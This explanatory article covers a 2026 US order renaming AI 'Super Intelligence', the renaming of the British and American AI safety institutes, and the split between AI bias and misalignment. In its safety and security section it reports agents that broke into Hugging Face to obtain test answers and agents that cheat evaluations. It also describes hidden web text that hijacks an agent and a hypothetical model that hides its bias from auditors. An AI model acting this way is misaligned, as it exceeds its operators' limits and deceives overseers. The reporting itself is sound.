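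## The US order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that the American government would call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and within a week he had signed an order to that effect. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence the day after the speech. The term had meant a machine far beyond human ability, but the executive branch now applies it to chatbots and spam filters as well.

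### How Trump arrived at the name

Trump originally objected to the word "artificial". When he launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius", and that he really wanted to change the name. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, reports that he tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025 while signing an order against state AI laws. Hendrix also reports that on 19 September 2026 he opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with options that included "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

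Three days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that all American documents would say "Super Intelligence", or SI, and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. "Let's see if I have any power," he added. A State Department official then told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" in their documents and positions, and to say "SI" in speeches and to the press. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the term at the Security Council the next day. Trump also asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order cites no other consultation.

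Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. It directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and to "not acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence" in any applicable setting. The stated reason is that federal language should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a further argument, that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. According to an accompanying fact sheet, the old name implied mere copying. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

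Those arguments concern the most advanced systems. The order's definition covers a great many others.

### What counts as Super Intelligence

Section 3(a) of the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) gives "artificial intelligence." That definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, includes even systems that only make recommendations.

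Suppose an online shop's program learns from past orders that people who buy torches often buy batteries, and it offers batteries to the next person who buys a torch. People have given it the objective of selling more. It takes in data, builds a simple model automatically and makes a recommendation, so it counts as Super Intelligence under the order. If an employee had typed in the pairings by hand, the answer would be less clear, because the statute also describes systems that form their models through automated analysis.

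The shop's program is nowhere near superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's sense. A system that met Bostrom's definition would almost certainly also be Super Intelligence under the federal term, which covers nearly everything else called AI too. An official who wants to talk only about machines that outthink people now needs a different phrase. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer published the day after the UN speech, noted that Trump was renaming AI with "an existing term of art".

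In the terms of earlier disputes, the order gives AI a campaign label that promotes the technology but leaves its legal definition unchanged.

### What the order changes in law

The order applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the term "artificial intelligence" remains in every act of Congress that uses it. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a note to clients from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the order changes federal terminology, but that federal law will cover the same technologies unless Congress amends the statutes.

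The order also did not set a date for agencies to switch terms (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, chose 16 November, seven weeks after the signing. Its notice (FDA, 2026) gives the most detailed official account of what happens to each kind of document.

| Document | Wording at the FDA since 16 November 2026 |
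|---|---|
| New guidance or press release | "Super Intelligence" |
| Statute or regulation quoted in a new document | "Artificial intelligence", if that is how it was written |
| Existing guidance | Unchanged until its next substantive revision |
| Forms, databases and web pages | Unchanged until their next routine update |
| A company's product name or label | No new requirement |

A company that sells software for spotting tumours on scans might read new guidance about "SI" that quotes a regulation about "AI", with both terms referring to its product. It must submit the same evidence as before and can still call the product AI on the box. The FDA's notice also covers tobacco, food and veterinary products.

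Lawyers writing about the order mostly worry about having two vocabularies. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises companies that agencies may use "SI" while state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires continue to use "AI", and that the two terms may not match in every setting. Suppose a federal buyer asks a supplier whether a program that recommends batteries uses Super Intelligence. Under the order's definition the answer is yes, but a supplier who knows only the established meaning would honestly say no. Including the definition in the questionnaire would prevent this mistake, and no cases have been reported so far.

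### The definition due on 28 November

The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose legislative language that would define Super Intelligence in federal law. He was also to consider whether that definition should replace the statutory one for AI, and to recommend any further action the president might take. The deadline was 28 November.

There was no sign by early December that he had published a proposal. He may still have met the deadline, because under the order he was to send the text to the president and did not have to release it. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the borrowed definition as current.

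This proposal matters more than the renaming, because a new definition could change what laws cover. Swapping the words alone would not change the laws' scope. But the order justifies the new name by what frontier systems can do, and a definition based on that reasoning might cover only those systems. Wiley Rein's note lists several laws whose wording the proposal might affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the provisions behind federal research and standards work on AI. If "Super Intelligence" replaced "artificial intelligence" in these laws and meant only frontier models, a programme to test the reliability of licence plate readers could lose its legal basis. No text has appeared yet, so these effects are conjecture, and Congress would have to pass any change.

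Trump has promised to go further without Congress. In a post on 27 October, he said that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term in all relevant documents "and everything else". He did not say what legal instrument he would use, and the September order had already directed agencies to stop using the term.

### Who adopted the term

Several technology executives adopted the term quickly. Michael Dell titled a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the signing. Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" and said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg used the term on Meta's quarterly earnings call, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended it in a television interview. The order binds only the executive branch, so none of them had to use the term. But their companies all stood to gain from the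 president's goodwill, and a name that made their products sound more powerful had no downside for them. Meta had called its own research division Superintelligence Labs since 2025, so the word was already becoming a marketing term before Trump adopted it.

On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to go on saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" Washington adopted. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, defended the older meaning of "super intelligence". He wrote on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier model that was close to the "high bar of super intelligence" or had reached it.

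Usage within the government changed slowly and unevenly. On 2 October, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", by Inside the Suits' count. Six days later, Trump said people who still used the term "artificial intelligence" were "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House was still using the term. By 29 October, AI.gov had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI".

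Other pages still use both terms. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, its project to secure the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then wrote "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. The Pentagon has also adopted "Super Intelligence", although Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

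The White House also applied the new name to earlier policies. Its fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", though nobody used those words at the time. It did not change the title of "America's AI Action Plan". A historian or lawyer who searches federal records for one term will miss some documents that use the other.

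### The industry accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the order a few hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Executives signed a separate accord with the government the same day (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump later called it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

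The White House had not posted the accord's text by the evening of 5 October. Trump posted a page with his signature and those of six executives: Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Stanciuc describes the page as part of the order, but an executive order needs only the president's signature, so the signatures may well be for the accord.

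The only evidence that a flattering name helped the companies escape regulation is that the executive order and the industry accord appeared together. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An administration with that preference would have sought a voluntary accord whatever it called the technology, and the companies had strong reason to sign one.

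On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence heads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The other officials in charge run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and the government's personnel office. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Anyone who knew only the established meaning of "super intelligence" could easily think the government had set up a body to deal with machines smarter than people, but the name also covers a shop's recommendation program.

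### "Super intelligence" and "human control" in talks with China

In an early diplomatic use of the term, Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that SI offered opportunities for economic growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might slow it down. The United States had opposed such bodies before, so the argument did not depend on the name. Under the order, "SI" and "AI" refer to the same subject, but other governments that say "AI" now have to work out whether that is true of an American paper on "SI".

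The same question arises over US talks with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue between the two governments and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). If "super intelligence" has its established meaning, the dialogue is about systems that nobody has built yet, and loss of control would presumably be high on the agenda. If it has the order's meaning, the dialogue could cover anything from targeting software to chatbots. The incident channel suggests the broader reading, since incidents involve systems that exist.

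There is little evidence that China has accepted the term, which both sides would need to use for it to work in negotiations. In an interview recorded on 6 November, Trump said that President Xi was "all in to SI, as I call it", which suggests that Trump was using his own term.

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen later that month, and their governments gave different accounts. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which the US government funds, reported this under the headline *US, China leaders agree on human control of military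 SI...* (November 2026) and noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

The Chinese phrase is broader than Bessent's because it is not limited to the military. It is also vaguer, and could refer to a general's authority over a drone, a company's ability to switch off a model, or the principle that machines should serve people. Bessent's version requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, an analyst may approve targets suggested by a program such as Maven but have little time to check them. In 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

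The term "SI" has little to do with these differences. If both governments had said "AI", "control" and "involved" would still mean different things, and each government could still have described the conversation to its public however it liked, because there was no joint text. The new name adds some uncertainty about which systems the talks concern, but the uncertainty about what either side promised is more serious.

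### Have supporters of a ban lost their word?

People who want to prohibit superintelligence have reason to dislike the order. A voter who knows that the government's AI website is called SI.gov, and then hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, might conclude that he wants to ban ChatGPT. On 6 November Trump posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". He may have meant only that he favours AI, but the sentence reads like an endorsement of what campaigners want to ban. The word might also become less alarming if people associate it with everyday uses of AI such as product recommendations.

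Some publications have already confused the two terms. The older term is usually spelled as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words, a distinction that helps readers only a little and is lost in speech. Newsweek's headline for Giella's article wrote Trump's term as one word, as did the summary of Dickey's analysis on the website of a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Giella also quotes Guy Zidkia, head of the company mylo AI, who defines superintelligence as intelligence beyond the best human minds in virtually every field, and then says that adopting the term recognises where the industry is already heading. His definition does not fit most of what the order covers.

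Nobody has shown that this confusion has reduced support for the campaign. Sanders still uses "superintelligence" in its older sense. In the first week of December he declared AI a national emergency and again asked Congress to ban superintelligence. Roll Call reported that his bill with Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, so the bill uses "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general and "superintelligence" for what it prohibits. Even at Meta, which has adopted Trump's term, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang still uses the word for something beyond today's products. He recently warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

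The order also does not change what a ban would cover. The Sanders-Casar bill contains its own definitions of superintelligence, and a court would apply those regardless of the wording on federal websites. The order does not apply to the British bill. A future American statute that defined "Super Intelligence" as AI in general would make a ban more awkward to draft, but its sponsors could resolve that in a sentence. They already call their target "artificial superintelligence", and the word "artificial", which Trump objects to, now helps distinguish that target from AI in general.

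Trump does not seem to have set out to adopt the campaigners' term. He was complaining about the word "artificial" three months before the Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition in October 2025, and he considered several other names. In December 2025 he favoured "supreme intelligence", which would not have taken over the campaign's term. Hendrix connects the choice to Trump's wish to appear dominant, which fits his administration's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. That wish explains why he wanted a grander name for AI, but not why he settled on "super intelligence".

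The order may even help the campaign. Listeners used to associate "superintelligence" with science fiction, and now diplomats, drug regulators and generals use a very similar term every day. But people can hear a word often without thinking about what it used to mean. On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the United States, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether the cause might be related to AI. "We call it 'SI' around here," Mullin replied, referring to a possible software fault, and said that he could not rule anything out.

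Trump has come closest to connecting the new name with the old worry. Giella reports that on 4 December he said the technology was not artificial but super, then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that some care was needed. It would have been hard to make that remark about the word "artificial". But a month earlier he had said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind, so he may have been repeating an opinion he already held.

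## "AI safety" and "AI security"

In autumn 2026, after Trump's order, the US government office that tests AI models also changed its name, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This was its third name in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute and dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

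### What each word covers

"Safety" usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, such as the collapse of a weak bridge. "Security" means protection from people who intend harm, such as bank robbers, and governments also use the word for protecting the state.

AI makes safety and security harder to separate. Suppose a criminal asks a model to help break into a hospital's network, and it does. The model followed the criminal's instructions, and the criminal intended the harm, so this is a security problem. The developer would probably also call it a safety failure, because "safety training" was supposed to make the model refuse.

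Some incidents fit both terms. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, which is a safety problem because nobody asked them to break in. It is also a security problem, since Hugging Face's security staff had to deal with an intruder in its systems.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), distinguishes "control incidents" from cybersecurity incidents, though one event can be both. The AI system is the source of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break limits its operator has set. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target.

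| Case | Safety problem? | Security problem? | Control incident in the US guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network | Yes, if the model should have refused | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers to finish a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private files | Arguable | Yes | No |
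| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had forbidden | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A benefits tool wrongly flags claimants from one ethnic group | Yes, in the broad sense | No | No |

The hidden text does not cause a control incident, because the three agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. In its press release, the NSA (2026) described the same guidance more loosely, as dealing with significant actions "outside of the user's intent". That wording would cover the hidden text, since the user did not intend to send anyone the files.

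Computer scientists also use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. The British institute mostly uses the term to mean protecting the country from what AI can do.

### Britain's institute before and after

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, set out the British government's original plans for the institute. The government wanted it to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, for signs that people might lose control of the models, and for effects on society, including biased outputs and discrimination.

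Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

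Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. His description was true of the tests for weapons and hacking, but the 2023 plan had also included bias.

Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (checking that AI products do what their makers promise). He also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and he called the institute "critical" to dealing with these risks. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit, even though it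 can happen without a hostile person.

The institute's later work supports this. Its research agenda of May 2025 made "AI alignment and control" one of three priorities, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. It then set up the Alignment Project, which offers researchers up to £1 million each to work on making AI systems behave as intended. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told Greenberg, a reporter at the technology site Digit, that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that the institute was studying abilities that might help AI evade human control and models' tendency to take misaligned actions.

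Staff numbers also rose. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and the AI Security Institute now says it has recruited more than 100. Its budget is harder to compare over time because the £100 million announced for its predecessor in 2023 was not an annual sum. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Work on loss of control grew under the new name, but so did the institute as a whole. Without a breakdown of spending, outsiders cannot tell whether loss of control now makes up a larger share of the institute's work.

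By autumn 2026, ministers were treating loss of control as a matter for security law. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that they would consider adding protections to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to cover cases "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The bill, which was written to counter hackers, might become one of the first British laws to deal with misaligned AI.

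### The American centre

The US institute opened under President Biden, whose administration had obtained voluntary promises from companies about "safe, secure, and transparent development". In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI but kept the institute.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which drops the word "safety". In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then said that the centre would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

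The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign influence and the possibility of "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems made by America's adversaries. Loss of control is not listed. A Chinese model that secretly worked against its users would clearly fall within the centre's remit, but an American one would do so only if officials considered the risk demonstrable. Oddly for a body that tests products for danger, the centre was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

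The centre continued to test AI models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit Lutnick's instructions. The centre also worked with the company Scale AI to produce 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 leading models took the test and usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry.

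The centre also continued some research on misbehaving models, as shown by its blog post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. In October 2026, it helped write the guidance on control incidents. By then AI agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' computers, so the risk was demonstrable by any standard. Those events explain the centre's renewed attention to control much better than any of its names do.

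Money and staffing have been bigger problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), an online summary, gives the same figure for the centre's first budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this arrangement will let politicians soften the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

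In the latest renaming, the same government gave the same office a new name but left its tasks alone. The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming is harder to interpret because the name and the remit changed together after a change of president, and the new president's priorities are enough to explain both.

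### Summits on safety, action and impact

The international summits that began at Bletchley Park dropped the word "safety" from their names. The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 issued a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", which added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals. France then called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

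JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris AI summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The summit's final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" among desirable qualities but did not repeat the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

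In New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and created no duties.

| Declaration | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
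| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The summits' titles do not predict which countries signed their declarations. The United States signed declarations from a "Safety" summit and an "Impact" summit, but between the two its government changed and it rejected the Paris declaration. The titles mostly reflected what each host wanted. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI.

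Even so, the change of subject meant that loss of control had to compete with more topics for time. Severe risks dominated the agenda at Bletchley, but a meeting on "impact" can cover farming, schools, languages and electricity. Britain has since looked for another forum. In November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must always retain control over AI (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027.

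The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. When the name changed, the British and American members were no longer called safety institutes, while those of Japan, South Korea and Canada still were. All the members can accept the term "measurement" because they all do it and don't have to agree on what the measurements are for.

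### One word in Chinese

Chinese speakers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. Engineers who need to be exact add another word, writing *gongneng anquan* ("functional safety") for machinery that must not fail dangerously and *xinxi anquan* ("information security") for data that must not leak.

Britain's renaming of its "AI Safety Institute" as the "AI Security Institute" is lost in a literal Chinese translation, because the two names translate identically. A Chinese reader would need the English name or a translator's note to notice the change.

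Translators working from Chinese into English have to choose between the two words. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for companies that offer chatbots and image generators. The committee's English title uses "security", but CSET, the Georgetown research centre, translated the word as "safety". The standard requires companies to screen for content that incites people to overthrow the state and content that discriminates by ethnicity or sex. An American might not expect a "safety" standard to include political censorship, or a "security" standard to include rules against discrimination, which the British institute has put outside its own work on security.

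Official international texts have the same difficulty. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the United States and supported by China, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Chinese version translates "safe" as *anquan* and "secure" as *kekao*, which usually means "reliable". So even when diplomats insist on listing safety and security separately in English, the Chinese text may not separate them.

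The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it useful in negotiations but also risky. The American and Chinese governments could easily promise to cooperate on AI *anquan*. American officials might think they had agreed to share information about agents that escape from tests, while Chinese officials might cite the same promise when they ask for help against software that spreads subversive material. An agreement can avoid this confusion by naming the danger, as Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons did.

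### Did "security" protect the work on severe risks?

Some people who worry about extreme risks think the new names disguise work that hasn't changed. They argue that politicians had come to associate "safety" with censorship and excessive caution, and that "security" let officials continue the same research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describes the American change this way and welcomes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao (2025) disagrees, calling the change a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition.

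The camouflage theory fits the United States better than Britain, because Vance was hostile to talk of safety. A body called the AI Safety Institute would have been an easy target for an administration that had just revoked the order behind much of the institute's work. But the centre also had supporters who cared about more than its name. Companies wanted a single office to deal with, and OpenAI asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The new name may have helped the centre survive its first year under Trump, but it did not bring a larger budget or a lasting director.

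Kyle's government was not hostile to the research. It quoted Bengio's report approvingly and paid for more work on alignment, and it probably would have done so whatever the institute was called. The British name was more likely meant to reassure Washington and the technology industry. The government announced it alongside a partnership with Anthropic, in a press release about economic growth.

Critics who say Britain dropped whole classes of harm are right about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle replied that his department handled bias elsewhere, but that work was on a much smaller scale. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 in grants when it opened in 2023, while the AI Security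 Institute's budget is tens of millions of pounds a year. It is less clear how much bias research the institute was doing in early 2025, so the change may have prevented future work more than it ended existing projects.

Ministers could have excluded bias by changing the institute's instructions, without renaming it, but the new name made the exclusion easier to defend. A minister who says a safety institute will ignore discrimination has to explain why discrimination is not a safety issue, but hardly anyone expects a security agency to deal with it.

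The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the change on security grounds. AI Now, an American research group critical of the industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain would turn its attention to military uses of frontier AI. It warned that attackers can exploit weaknesses in these models, so putting them into defence systems could make a country less secure. An institute that works closely with the armed forces may find it awkward to tell them that a system they want is not ready.

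"Security" also leaves out harm that involves neither bias nor an attacker. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their medicines may injure more of them than a fraudster does, without threatening the state. Loss of control has no human attacker either, but British officials included it because a system that evades its operators behaves much like an intruder. The chatbot does not behave this way, and under the 2025 remit the institute could make bad medical advice a priority only if it found a security implication.

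## "Misalignment", "loss of control" and "bias"

Britain's AI Security Institute excluded bias from its work but kept loss of control. Many researchers divide the two in the same way. People in AI ethics mostly study bias, while people in AI safety mostly study misalignment and loss of control, and the two groups have often argued over which problem deserves regulators' attention. Yet a single mistake in training can produce a system that both groups would consider part of their field.

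### One hiring model, two descriptions

Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applicants, using ten years of records of whom its managers hired and whom they turned down. The managers mostly hired men. The company deletes every applicant's name and sex, but the model still ranks applicants higher if they have characteristics that are more common among men, such as a career without a year's gap or a place in a university rugby team. These characteristics are proxies for sex. In the first month, 500 men and 500 women apply, and the model shortlists 100 men and 50 women. In the 2010s, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool with a similar fault.

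A lawyer for the rejected women would call this bias. The model shortlists 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women, and American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. An equality agency or an employment tribunal could act on those figures without examining the model or showing that anyone meant to discriminate. The employer would then have to show that the ranking identifies people who can do the job. If the employer couldn't, it might have to stop using the model and compensate the women.

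A safety researcher could call the same fault misalignment. The company wanted the best workers, but it trained the model to predict its managers' past choices, which the model learned to do well. Because shortlisting rates alone would not reveal what the model had learned, the researcher would change one detail at a time in otherwise identical applications, try applicants unlike any in the records, and check whether the model behaved the same way when nobody was testing it. The remedy is to train the model to predict something else, perhaps later performance at work, and test again, though the new model might learn the old preference if the same managers rated that performance.

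Few regulators deal with problems that fit that second description. In the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, could ask how the company chose its training data. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would have a role only if the tool ran on one.

"Bias" and "misalignment" describe different problems. If a prejudiced employer wants a hiring model that prefers men and gets one, the model is biased but does what its user intended. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a test is misaligned but harms no particular group. "Loss of control" fits the hiring model badly because the company can switch it off. The term would fit better if the model hid its preference during audits and the company could not train it to stop.

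### The letters of 2023

The quarrel between the two fields became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The dangers it listed included "loss of control of our civilization", according to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. The institute cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, in support.

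Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from "the acts of people and corporations". They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

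The two texts assign responsibility differently. "Loss of control" describes a machine that acts while people look on, which suggests limiting what laboratories may build. The reply describes companies that choose to sell and use faulty products, which suggests holding them responsible for the results. A regulator could do both, but those who wrote the reply also distrusted the people behind the letter. Axbom (2023) quotes a passage that calls the Future of Life Institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the distant future. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

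The one-sentence statement of May 2023 moved further from present harms. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and more than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). It does not mention bias. It also does not mention misalignment or loss of control, so someone who mainly feared terrorists with an engineered virus could sign it alongside someone who feared machines that disobey people.

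Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and Bender answered in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that research reports from AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and use fearmongering terms such as "existential risk". The word "imaginary" is harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethical scientist when the pause letter appeared. But the break-in does not show that regulators had been giving enough attention to wrongful arrests. Researchers have since used surveys to test whether talk of extinction draws concern away from such harms.

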